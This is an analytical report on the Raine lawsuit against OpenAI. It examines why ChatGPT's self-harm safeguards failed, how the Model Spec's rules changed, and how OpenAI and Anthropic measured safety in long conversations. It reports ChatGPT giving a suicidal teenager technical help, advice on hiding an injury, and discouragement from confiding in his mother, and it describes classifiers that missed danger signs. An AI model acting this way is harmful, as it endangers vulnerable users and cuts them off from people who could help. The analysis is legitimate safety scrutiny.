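Adam was also writing far more, so the increase in flags does not show that a larger share of his messages concerned self-harm. The table uses 36 for "a few dozen" chats a day and counts each chat as one message from Adam. The flag counts come from the complaint, except for the 37 a week inferred above.

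| Assumption | Adam's messages per week | Flags per week | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, 36 messages a day | 252 | 2.5 | 1.0% |
| April, 300 messages every day | 2,100 | 20 | 1.0% |
| April, 300 messages every day, more flags | 2,100 | 37 | 1.8% |
| April, 100 messages on an average day | 700 | 20 | 2.9% |

The inputs are poor enough that the figures are compatible with a flat share and also with one that tripled. Taken at face value, flags and messages both grew about eightfold and the share stayed near 1%. But the winter row combines December's flags with January's message volume, because the complaint doesn't give December's message count. "A few dozen" messages a day could easily be 24 or 60, which would put the winter share anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If 300 a day was a peak, the share in April was higher, and if the flags include ChatGPT's replies, every share in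 the table is too high.

Volume matters by itself because of exposure. If every message has the same chance *p* of getting an unsafe reply, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* messages is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1%, this rises from about 1% over 10 messages to 95% over 3,000, or ten days' worth at 300 a day.

For Adam, *n* should be closer to the number of messages about self-harm, because most of his messages gave ChatGPT little opportunity to fail in this way. With 377 such messages and the same failure rate, the chance of at least one unsafe reply falls to 31%. At a failure rate of 1%, it is 98%.

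At a rate of 0.1%, one would expect three unsafe replies in 3,000 messages, and less than one in 377 messages, but the complaint's excerpts from late March and April alone contain more than three. A constant rate could still produce this record, but only if it were well above 0.1% for messages about self-harm. That would suggest the safeguards were weak throughout.

The failures are probably not independent either. An unsafe reply becomes part of the context for the next reply in the same chat, so failures probably come in clusters. Several unsafe replies in one night may be closer to a single failure than to several unrelated ones.

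### The costs of acting on flags

OpenAI was adjusting its classifiers' thresholds in August 2025 because the classifiers had underestimated the severity of some content. This might help with a message that scores 60% or 80%, but not with an image that scores 0%, which passes any threshold above zero. To catch that image, OpenAI would have to improve the classifier or give it the surrounding conversation. *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told employees that some of the replies Adam received shortly before his death showed where safeguards "did not work as intended".

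Lower thresholds bring more false alarms, which is a serious problem with as many users as ChatGPT has. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, express suicidal intent. WKBW quoted the company's more careful wording, "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent".

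OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate, so this calculation uses a hypothetical detector that finds 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Each week it would correctly flag about 1.1 million users and wrongly flag about 8 million, so roughly seven in eight alarms would be false. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, the company would need around 19,000 full-time reviewers. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make more than half of the alarms correct.

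High accuracy is weak evidence that the Moderation API can detect self-harm content, because so few users are at risk. If the share is 0.15%, a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.85% of all users, which is higher than the "up to 99.8%" accuracy on self-harm content that the parents cite from OpenAI's documentation.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Showing someone a helpline number they do not need does very little harm, but sending the police to their home could be frightening or dangerous. A company could reserve stronger measures for accounts with many high scores over several weeks. Adam's account would have met that standard, but a crime writer's might too.

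Some experts want moderators to read chats that suggest mental distress, The New York Times reported, but users could see this as a violation of their privacy. When the paper asked when staff might view a conversation, OpenAI pointed to a help page that listed investigating abuse or security incidents, a user's request, legal reasons and improving the model. The page did not list concern for a user's safety. In September 2026 two users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

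People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to raise an alarm. A member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that an earlier version of ChatGPT gave a crisis hotline and otherwise did not engage. Users found this jarring because they valued using the chatbot as a diary, and experts advised the company that continuing to talk might offer better support. OpenAI settled on a model that shares resources and keeps talking.

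It is hard to know how confiding in a chatbot that alerts nobody affects a person's chance of telling someone else. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst whose parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly but not what she was telling the chatbot. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told WKBW that the family cannot know whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person without it. Maria Raine is devastated that no system alerted her that her son's life was in danger. An alert might have made Adam stop confiding at all, but he had written two weeks before he died that he wanted someone at home to notice and stop him.

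## What OpenAI's written rules told the model to do

Adam's parents say the safeguards failed because ChatGPT behaved much as OpenAI had told it to. They blame the changes OpenAI made to its rules in May 2024 and February 2025, and dismiss erosion of the safeguards as a distraction.

In the amended complaint, however, Edelson PC uses both explanations. The negligence claim alleges that the looser rules and the degradation of the safeguards combined into a "deadly feedback loop", although the family's case does not depend on the degradation.

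### The 2022 guidelines

The oldest text, the *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, dates from July 2022, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI used it in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The passage reproduced in the complaint calls for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when users request inappropriate content. The guidelines list self-harm content as inappropriate and define it as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm".

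The wording is narrower than the lawyers' reading of it as a duty to refuse any discussion of suicide. Someone who asks about methods is probably requesting content that depicts self-harm, so the rule would have covered the questions that Adam's parents say he was asking by January 2025. But the passage has no instruction for users who disclose suicidal feelings without requesting such content, as Adam did in December when he wrote that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. It doesn't mention crisis referrals either.

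OpenAI may have been stricter in practice than in its written rules. A safety team member described an earlier, hotline-only version of ChatGPT to The New York Times, which is close to the family's account. But OpenAI says it has trained its models to use supportive language since early 2023. If so, it began moving away from flat refusal more than a year before the date in the complaint. OpenAI gave the 2023 date on the day the Raines sued, when it had an obvious interest in doing so, and neither account includes dated examples of replies.

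### The first Model Spec, May 2024

On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. When users raised mental health topics, OpenAI asked the model to let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources when applicable. The model "should not change or quit the conversation". The lawyers acknowledge that OpenAI also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm.

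The new passage told the model to stay in the conversation, a real change from the 2022 passage, which offered only a refusal. The complaint is inconsistent about whether OpenAI dropped refusal altogether. One passage alleges that the May 2024 version eliminated the refusal rule. Another states that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources". A third dates the removal of automatic refusal to February 2025. The simplest way to reconcile the first two is that ChatGPT still had to refuse requests for harmful information but no longer had to refuse the conversation around them.

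OpenAI released GPT-4o five days after publishing its *Model Spec* (2024), so the model could hardly have learned from the finished document before launch. The *Model Spec* describes itself as a first draft that the company had "not yet used" in its current form. OpenAI intended to give it to researchers and data labelers for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's replies and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

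GPT-4o may still have learned the instruction to stay in the conversation. OpenAI said that parts of the draft came from documents it had already used in this training, and those parts could have included the instruction. Later updates to GPT-4o could also have used the published version. OpenAI may therefore have published the instruction well before or after any model began to follow it.

### The February 2025 revision

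The next version, which OpenAI (2025) published on 12 February, ranks instructions by authority. Platform rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. Developers' instructions come next, then users', then guidelines, which context alone can override. The model's own earlier replies have no authority, and the model should not let them influence how it interprets higher-ranking rules. Months of friendly conversation should therefore not weaken a platform rule, and if the safeguards eroded, ChatGPT was departing from these instructions.

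Two sections deal directly with suicide. Under one, which has platform authority, the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The model must also convey that the user is not alone, and always advise getting immediate help when the user is in imminent danger. In the example, a user asks about methods, and the approved reply refuses, gives the 988 number, suggests contacting a trusted person or a professional, and offers to keep listening.

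The other section, on mental health discussions, tells the model to "never change or quit the conversation". This section has only user-level authority, so the ban on enabling self-harm takes priority if the two conflict. The approved reply follows both instructions by refusing the information and continuing the conversation, although the lawyers call the two an unresolvable contradiction. In another example, which helps to explain what "change" means, OpenAI marks a reply as a violation when it expresses discomfort with the subject and proposes a different one. The rule forbids ChatGPT to brush off a suicidal user, but it does not require an answer to the next question about methods.

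The lawyers also object to OpenAI putting the self-harm rule under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations" instead of on the list of disallowed content. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the family's case, states that OpenAI had downgraded the ban to a duty to take care and try to prevent "imminent" harm, so that ChatGPT could help as long as death was not happening at that moment.

The text does not support that reading, because the ban on enabling self-harm has no condition about imminence, and the user in its example gives no sign of being about to act. The heading does not make the rules under it optional either, since the same part of the document requires the model to refuse to help someone build a bomb. It is also doubtful that OpenAI took self-harm off the disallowed list in February. The complaint reproduces no earlier Model Spec list that includes it, and alleges that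 the May 2024 version had already ended categorical refusal.

### Where the family's argument is stronger

One change in wording between the two versions helps the family because it made a referral one option among several, at least for users who were not in imminent danger. In May 2024, the model was to encourage users to seek support and provide crisis resources when applicable. In February 2025, it was to "gently encourage users to consider" additional support when appropriate, praise their positive behavior "and/or" provide crisis resources.

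According to the lawyers, ChatGPT gently suggested reaching out in March, which fits that wording. But a person who says he will act tonight is in imminent danger, and the platform rule called for advising such a person to get immediate help. The complaint does not give the exact words of the replies, so it does not show whether they met that standard.

The lawyers also argue that the February text laid out a three-step script of acknowledging the emotion, reassuring the person and keeping them engaged. They match these steps to ChatGPT's replies on 10 and 11 April, and both replies do begin by affirming what Adam felt and end by inviting him to continue. But their summary omits important parts of the rule, which also prohibits the model from normalizing harmful behavior or pretending to know what the user is going through. ChatGPT plainly normalized suicide when it told a suicidal teenager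 that he did not owe his parents survival. It may have learned the warm manner that OpenAI asked for much better than the limits on it. If so, the rule contributed to the failure even though the reply violated it.

The rules are much harder to blame for ChatGPT's advice on hiding an injury. In one of the February examples, a user with an eating disorder wants to hide it from other people, and the approved reply describes hiding it as unhealthy. Nothing the three texts say about self-harm calls for the technical help that ChatGPT allegedly gave on the last night.

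The family's lawyers also argue that the Model Spec made it impossible to identify requests that were really about suicide, because it told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and forbade it to ask users what they meant. In the February version, the ban on asking is in the section on illicit behavior, where it applies when the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer. A model trained on many examples of this kind could carry the habit over to self-harm and accept innocent explanations too readily, as ChatGPT did on 21 March, and it would have this weakness from the first turn of a conversation.

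Adam's intent was quite clear by then, and the lawyers reply that ChatGPT was instructed to ignore what it had accumulated about him and assume innocence each time. But under the February text, the model was supposed to take user history into account when it was available, and to err toward treating earlier context as still relevant.

However, the same document says that a ChatGPT conversation may grow too long for the model to process, in which case the software cuts the history and keeps the newest and most relevant parts. The lawyers write that on 21 March ChatGPT had the full history of Adam's suicidal thoughts, but that may not be true if he was in a very long chat. An early warning sign could have dropped out of the context, and replies could have become less safe even if the model's training held up as well as before.

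### Do the dates fit?

According to the complaint, ChatGPT began discussing suicide methods with Adam by January 2025. The February revision came too late to have caused that, unless OpenAI had trained the model on the new wording before publishing it. The May 2024 version is early enough to be a possible cause, since Adam only began using ChatGPT regularly that September. But this also means there are no conversations of his from before that version to compare with the later ones.

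The family points to what happened after February. *News Alert* gives monthly figures that are more detailed than those in the complaint:

| Month in 2025 | Chats per day | Share containing self-harm language | Implied number per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | "Few dozen" (36 assumed here) | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| March | 200 | 11% | 22 |
| April | 300 | 17% | 51 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. It suggests that the "tenfold increase" in the complaint refers to the share of chats with self-harm language, and that the number of such chats grew nearly ninetyfold. Exposure would then explain far more than if the number had grown only tenfold. At a constant failure rate, ChatGPT would have produced about ninety times as many unsafe replies per day in April as in January.

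Fifty-one chats a day with "self-harm language" is more than 350 a week, but according to the complaint, the classifier flagged "over 20" messages a week in April, so "self-harm language" must be a much looser measure than a flag. If a "chat" here is a turn, the language may also be ChatGPT's rather than Adam's. Without a figure for February, we cannot tell whether the rise began before or after the revision.

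Even a sudden change in ChatGPT's replies would be hard to match to a rule. OpenAI warns in the February document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The company published another version on 11 April 2025, the day Adam died, so that version could hardly have affected his conversations. Researchers have to test whether a model follows its maker's published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) does this by using one model to judge how well another model's answers follow its specification.

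The gap between rules and training matters less for the legal claim of intentional misconduct, because a published rule is good evidence of what a company wanted, whatever the model went on to do. The complaint quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI writes the Model Spec so that people can see "how we intend for the model to behave". Judging by the February text, OpenAI wanted a model that kept talking with suicidal users and refused to help them harm themselves. The family can reasonably argue that it was reckless to attempt this with a model that could not reliably do both. It is harder to argue from the text that OpenAI meant the model to help users harm themselves.

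### Refusing or staying in the conversation

The lawyers cite an open letter that a group of clinicians published on 17 September 2025. The clinicians recommended that whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT immediately state that it is "not a human and cannot provide the support you need", then direct the user to someone they trust or, in the United States, to 988.

The standard response that the clinicians wanted includes a crisis referral, unlike the flat refusal of 2022. But it conflicts with the February 2025 rules, in which OpenAI lists a very similar reply as a violation. In that reply, the model opens by saying that it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a suicide hotline.

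OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update meant to help ChatGPT recognize distress, respond with care and guide people toward help. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced replies that fell short of the desired behavior by 65–80%. OpenAI defined the desired behavior itself, so the figure doesn't show whether it was right to keep the conversation going. OpenAI also set up a separate eight-member council to advise it on well-being, but Edelson PC objects that none of the members is an expert in suicide prevention.

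Whether the chatbot should turn people away depends largely on what they do next. If they call a helpline or wake a parent, a short reply that points them there is clearly better. If they close the app and talk to nobody, the chatbot has lost its chance to persuade them, and its refusal may feel like one more rejection. Some will open a new chat or go to another service. Neither the letter, as the complaint quotes it, nor OpenAI's percentage shows how often each of these happens.

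Continuing a conversation with a suicidal user adds risk even if the chatbot's safeguards do not weaken over time. Suppose that each reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe. Over 21 replies, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. A company that tells its model never to quit therefore needs a much lower failure rate per reply than one whose model ends the conversation, unless users simply start a new one. All the February examples about suicide consist of one message and one reply, so they do not show the model what to do when someone asks for the tenth time.

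OpenAI could have kept its instructions for the model to be supportive and never quit the conversation while still using separate software to end a chat or bring in a person after repeated danger signs. The Model Spec covers what the model writes, and OpenAI described it as only one part of its safety strategy, alongside measures such as monitoring.

The two camps also agree on more than the lawsuit suggests. Neither thinks a chatbot should give a suicidal user technical help or tell him to keep his plans from his family. Whether it should refuse or keep talking matters most for the long stretches in between, when ChatGPT was discussing Adam's despair with him night after night. Redirecting him early would have cut those conversations short, perhaps including the one on 27 March in which ChatGPT discouraged him from opening up to his mother.

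### What each explanation predicts

Loosened rules, erosion, exposure and missed detection lead to different predictions for similar messages sent at different points. Missed detection means that the model or a classifier fails to recognize the danger in a message. In the table, a fresh chat has an empty context and nothing carried over by memory.

| Explanation | First replies in a chat | Late replies in the same chat | Same message in a fresh chat |
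|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Mostly safe | Unsafe more often than the first replies | Mostly safe again |
| Loosened rules | Unsafe wherever the new rule allows it | About as unsafe as the first replies | No improvement |
| Missed detection | Safe if the danger is plain, unsafe if it is veiled | The same, or better if earlier messages make the danger clearer | The same, or worse because those clues are gone |
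| Exposure | A constant chance of failure | The same chance per message, with more failures in total | The same chance |

Several of these can be true at once. Suppose that the chance of an unsafe reply to a certain kind of message at turn *t* is *a* + *bt*. A looser rule makes *a* larger, erosion makes *b* greater than zero, and missed detection makes *a* larger for veiled messages than for plain ones. If a chat has *n* such turns, the expected number of unsafe replies is:

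*an* + *bn*(*n* + 1)/2

With invented values of 1% for *a* and 0.05 percentage points for *b*, a chat of 100 turns would have about 3.5 unsafe replies on average. One would come from the starting rate, simply because the chat has so many turns, and 2.5 would come from erosion. Both causes can contribute to the same failure, so proving that either weak rules or erosion played a part would not rule out the other.

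The loosened rules, which told the model not to quit the conversation, should have made it continue too long and refer the user to help too rarely. That describes the autumn and much of March fairly well. The rule against quitting would not by itself have led the model to give technical instructions, since the ban on enabling self-harm still applied.

The allegation that ChatGPT often gave no warning in a first exchange suggests that the erosion of its safeguards over long conversations was not the only cause. It does not show that the rules were at fault, because missed detection or a constantly high failure rate would produce the same pattern. Missed detection does not explain the replies of 10 March well, since ChatGPT correctly named what Adam was describing, but it could plausibly explain those of December. Fresh chats would be especially useful for distinguishing erosion from the other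 causes, but the public can rarely identify them in the excerpts.

### The rules since Adam's death

*News Alert* claimed on 22 October 2025 that the guidelines in place when Adam died had not changed. OpenAI had revised the Model Spec on 12 September, but its *Model Release Notes* mainly describe new principles for AI agents and the renaming of the top authority level from "platform" to "root". The revision also replaced the earlier style of refusal with "safe completion", which OpenAI expected to make the model more helpful and more open about its limits. The claim may therefore have been accurate for the self-harm rules.

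On 27 October, OpenAI extended the self-harm section of its rules to cover signs of delusions and mania, telling the model to acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing harmful ideas. It also added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the model. That section would apply to replies like the one in which ChatGPT proposed being the first place where someone really saw Adam.

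The principles for users aged 13 to 17, added in December 2025, address what went wrong even more directly. The model should refuse to take part in self-harm or in any effort to conceal harm, and it should encourage the teenager to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. If ChatGPT had treated Adam as a minor, these rules would have forbidden its advice on hiding an injury and its suggestion that he not confide in his mother. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how the model should handle relationships with teenagers.

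As OpenAI describes them, none of these changes restores the 2022 rule. In 2026, the company said it trained ChatGPT to recognize harmful intent from the surrounding context, refuse the request, de-escalate and guide the user toward support, so the model is still meant to refuse and offer support at the same time.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red lines and the basic order of authority unchanged. The self-harm rules therefore probably still combine a ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm with support and referral, but a general comparison could miss small edits, which the family's case partly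 rests on. Mowshowitz also noticed that the new text puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm when it explains the purpose of root-level rules, and thought this was a bad change.

The new version covers long conversations more fully. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a subsection called "consider context carefully", which explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person intends. Mowshowitz adds that the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it. For someone like Adam, that should mean reading an ambiguous question in light of what he disclosed weeks earlier. OpenAI still warns that its production models do not fully reflect the document, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

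## What OpenAI and Anthropic measured in longer conversations

OpenAI's rules were the same for conversations of any length, so a model that followed them would be as careful at the hundredth turn as at the first. Only tests can show whether OpenAI's models stayed that careful. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both published some test results, but most do not isolate the effect of length.

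### OpenAI's statement of 26 August 2025

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post that discussed long conversations in a single paragraph. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT gives a hotline at first but "might eventually" write an unsafe reply.

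The wording is heavily hedged, and OpenAI gave no supporting data. It did not specify how many messages it meant, how often the safeguards failed or which models were affected. In the same post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced "non-ideal" replies to mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, but that figure does not measure the effect of conversation length.

OpenAI claimed erosion when it wrote that the training itself may degrade. Its example fits exposure just as well, because a model with a small, constant failure rate would also tend to fail eventually. OpenAI also wrote of many messages "over a long period of time", which could mean one very long chat or months of separate ones.

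The post does not name Adam Raine. OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and said it had planned to share more only after its next major update.

### How GPT-4o scored 100% and 73.5%

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests, on 7 August 2025 and included scores for GPT-4o. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in a single-turn test, which grades one reply to one prompt, but 73.5% in a multi-turn test, which grades replies during a conversation. Adam's parents take this to mean that OpenAI's usual single-turn test had hidden a serious weakness.

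The scores are the share of replies that another language model judged not to violate OpenAI's policy. The lawyers describe them as success rates for "identifying" self-harm instructions, but a model can identify the danger and still give an unsafe reply, as ChatGPT did with Adam.

OpenAI had explained the two sets of test conversations three weeks earlier in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The lawyers' quotation from the GPT-5 card about "multiple rounds of prompt input and model response" matches that earlier description word for word, so OpenAI almost certainly used the same kinds of test for both cards. Recent models got nearly everything right on the older, standard set, so it could no longer show whether one model was safer than another. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, contains multi-turn conversations that resemble what people really send to ChatGPT. OpenAI deliberately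 made this set harder and warned readers to expect lower scores.

In October, OpenAI added that it had built the set around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. This kind of selection can sharply lower a score on its own. Suppose 95% of conversations about self-harm are easy and a model never fails them, while the other 5% are hard and it fails one in five. Its overall score is 99%. If its developer reruns only the conversations that went wrong, all of them will be hard, and the score will drop to 80% even if every conversation is the same length.

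GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, so some of the failures OpenAI collected may have been GPT-4o's. The drop from 100% to 73.5% therefore reflects harder cases as well as longer conversations, and the two scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

There may be another difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published that November, describes its tests of this kind as typically very long conversations "seeded with undesired behavior from past models". The model being tested reads a chat in which an older model has already behaved badly, then writes the next reply. If OpenAI built the August set the same way, the 73.5% measures how often GPT-4o replied safely after a conversation had gone wrong, not how often conversations go wrong in the first place.

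The table compares this score with other models' scores on the same kind of test. It shows the share of replies that did not violate OpenAI's policy, with separate scores for conversations about suicidal or self-harm intent and for requests for instructions.

| Model | Intent | Instructions | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not given in the complaint | 73.5% | GPT-5 card, August 2025 |
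| o3 | 86.6% | 89.4% | ChatGPT agent card, July 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | 90.8% | 94.7% | ChatGPT agent card, July 2025 |
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 87.4% | 80.5% | GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 93.3% | 89.0% | GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 |
| GPT-5 Instant, August version, rerun | 89.3% | 85.8% | GPT-5.1 card, November 2025 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version, rerun | 89.3% | 94.3% | GPT-5.1 card, November 2025 |
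| GPT-5.1 Instant | 90.9% | 95.0% | GPT-5.1 card, November 2025 |

GPT-4o failed on 26.5% of the requests for instructions, about two and a half times as often as o3, which OpenAI offered at the same time. The gap is decent evidence that GPT-4o was weak in difficult conversations even by the standards of mid-2025, though some of it may come from how OpenAI chose the cases. The first version of GPT-5 Instant in the table, which was ChatGPT's default model that August, still failed on about one in five.

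These scores are unstable across reruns. In October, the updated GPT-5 Instant seemed to have gained almost six points on intent, but when OpenAI tested both versions again for the November card, they tied at 89.3%. The gain on instructions was 8.5 points both times, which makes it much more credible.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

The parents use the two GPT-4o scores and the August statement to argue that OpenAI knew its safeguards broke down in long conversations, hid this from customers, the public and regulators, and kept selling the product. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested it almost entirely with isolated prompts, and that it admitted the problem only because of their lawsuit.

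The allegation about testing has some support. OpenAI called the older set its standard evaluation and described the multi-turn set as new in July 2025, so its main published test probably missed problems of this kind. But a card from August 2025 cannot establish what the company ran privately before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and the lawyers write only that the card "suggests" their allegation is true.

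OpenAI knew about the problem by 26 August 2025, when it wrote in a post that it had "learned over time" that the safeguards could be less reliable. OpenAI did not say in the post whether it had learned this by 11 April, the important date in Adam's case. The lawyers also leave this open, writing that OpenAI discovered the flaw either in its testing before the launch or in the months that followed.

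The first possibility fits poorly with another of their allegations, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. The less testing OpenAI did, the less likely it was to find a fault that shows up mainly in long conversations, so a rushed review is better evidence that OpenAI was negligent than that it knew about the fault.

Whether the concealment claim holds depends on the period. By the time the Raines sued, OpenAI had published two system cards showing lower scores in multi-turn tests, and GPT-4o's 73.5% score had been public for 19 days. The Raines' lawyers took that figure from OpenAI's own document. However, both cards came out after Adam's death, and a table in a technical document is a poor way to warn parents. The complaint quotes no warning from before April 2025 about long conversations. If internal records show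 that OpenAI's staff knew of the problem by then, the failure-to-warn claims will be much stronger.

The lawyers also misread the August post when they write that OpenAI acknowledged that multi-turn conversations are how people actually use ChatGPT. The post describes short exchanges as the common ones. The July card supports their claim better, because OpenAI described its multi-turn test conversations in that document as representative of real use.

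### The October 2025 results

OpenAI gave its first detailed figures on suicide-related conversations two months after the lawsuit. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader found that the 3 October update complied with OpenAI's desired behavior 91% of the time, up from 77% for the 15 August version. Neither version is the model that Adam used.

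Clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o and found 52% fewer undesired answers in this area (n=630). OpenAI did not give the underlying rates in the post. The rate could have dropped from 40% to about 19%, or from 4% to about 2%, and GPT-4o would have been much less safe in the first case.

OpenAI wrote a new set of tests for long conversations, based on real situations, and chose cases that were more likely to produce failures. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in these conversations. According to a chart caption, when users in long conversations ask for self-harm instructions, the October model is safer and its safety "holds up better" than before. This is the closest OpenAI came in 2025 to publishing a measurement of how safety erodes in long conversations, and it implies that the earlier model's safety held up less well. However, the results are for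 GPT-5, and OpenAI does not define reliability in the text of the post.

The 95% is also higher than the 91% on the general set. The two tests used different conversations and perhaps different standards, so the higher score doesn't show that GPT-5 gets safer as a conversation goes on. The same objection applies to the drop from 100% to 73.5%.

The grading adds more uncertainty. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations, and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

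κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the observed agreement is 74%. If each clinician rejects half of the replies, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.48, which is moderate. If each rejects a fifth, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.19, which is poor. OpenAI described the reliability as "fair" and did not give the rejection rates. Whatever those rates were, quite a few clinicians might disagree with some of the replies that count toward the 91%.

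Besides the 0.15% of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI estimated in the same post that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Such messages are so rare that it is hard to measure safety from real use. If OpenAI tried a new model on ten million messages, about 5,000 would contain these signs. If 1% of the replies to them were unsafe, there would be 50 unsafe replies. A model that was 20% worse would produce 60, but counts of this size typically vary by seven or eight by chance, so OpenAI could easily miss the change. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card that its early measurements from live use had wide error bars.

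### Simulated conversations in 2026

In the 2025 multi-turn tests, the model wrote only the last reply in a prewritten conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) introduced a method in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, and OpenAI grades every reply from the model. The simulated users are realistic but try to draw out unsafe replies.

This method is much closer to what happened to Adam, since the model has to continue a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) used it again in May. The table gives the self-harm scores from both cards.

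| Model | Fixed conversations, March | Fixed conversations, May | Simulated users, March | Simulated users, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 87.4% | 83.6% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 92.3% | 93.6% | 92.0% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 89.5% | 88.4% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Not tested | 87.8% | Not tested | 91.3% |

Newer models were not always safer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in both kinds of test. GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly lower still, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the models that reason before answering, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking did significantly better on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Thinking.

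When OpenAI tried GPT-5.3 Instant with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and it promised to investigate why its test results differed from live use. The regression may matter only in the extreme conversations that the tests were built to create, or it may be real but too rare to detect in a short trial.

The simulated conversations could provide good evidence about erosion, because OpenAI has a grade for every turn, but the cards give only the average. A model that scores 91% over conversations of 20 replies might fail 9% of the time throughout, or it might never fail in the first ten replies and fail 18% of the time in the last ten. Only the second pattern shows a problem with length, but the published score is the same for both. Failure rates by turn would distinguish them, and OpenAI could presumably calculate these from grades it already has.

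By September, OpenAI was also testing conversations about self-harm and violence in which a user's intent becomes clear only from the exchange as a whole, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The photograph Adam sent on his last night was a case of this kind, at least for a classifier that scored the image on its own. OpenAI reported significant gains on all of these tests. It also ran them with a safeguard that a test of a single chat cannot evaluate, because it combines warning signs from several conversations.

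### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic published a fuller comparison of short and long conversations in a December 2025 post on user well-being. It tested several Claude models in three ways, without the standing instructions it normally gives them. The table shows how often they responded appropriately.

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Multi-turn conversation | Continuing an old conversation |
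|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

As with OpenAI's scores, the drop in the multi-turn test may not be due to length alone, because Anthropic also applied more demanding criteria. It checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided both refusing too much and sharing too much. A reply could fall short of these criteria without being dangerous, so Opus 4.1's score of 56% does not mean that it put users at risk in the other 44% of conversations.

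Comparing models within a column is more useful, because they all took the same test. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 were 1.4 points apart on single messages, 30 points apart in multi-turn conversations, and 55 points apart when they continued old conversations. A developer who looked only at single messages would have thought the two models almost equally safe. These gaps support the Raines' criticism of single-turn testing better than GPT-4o's two scores do, although they come from another company's models.

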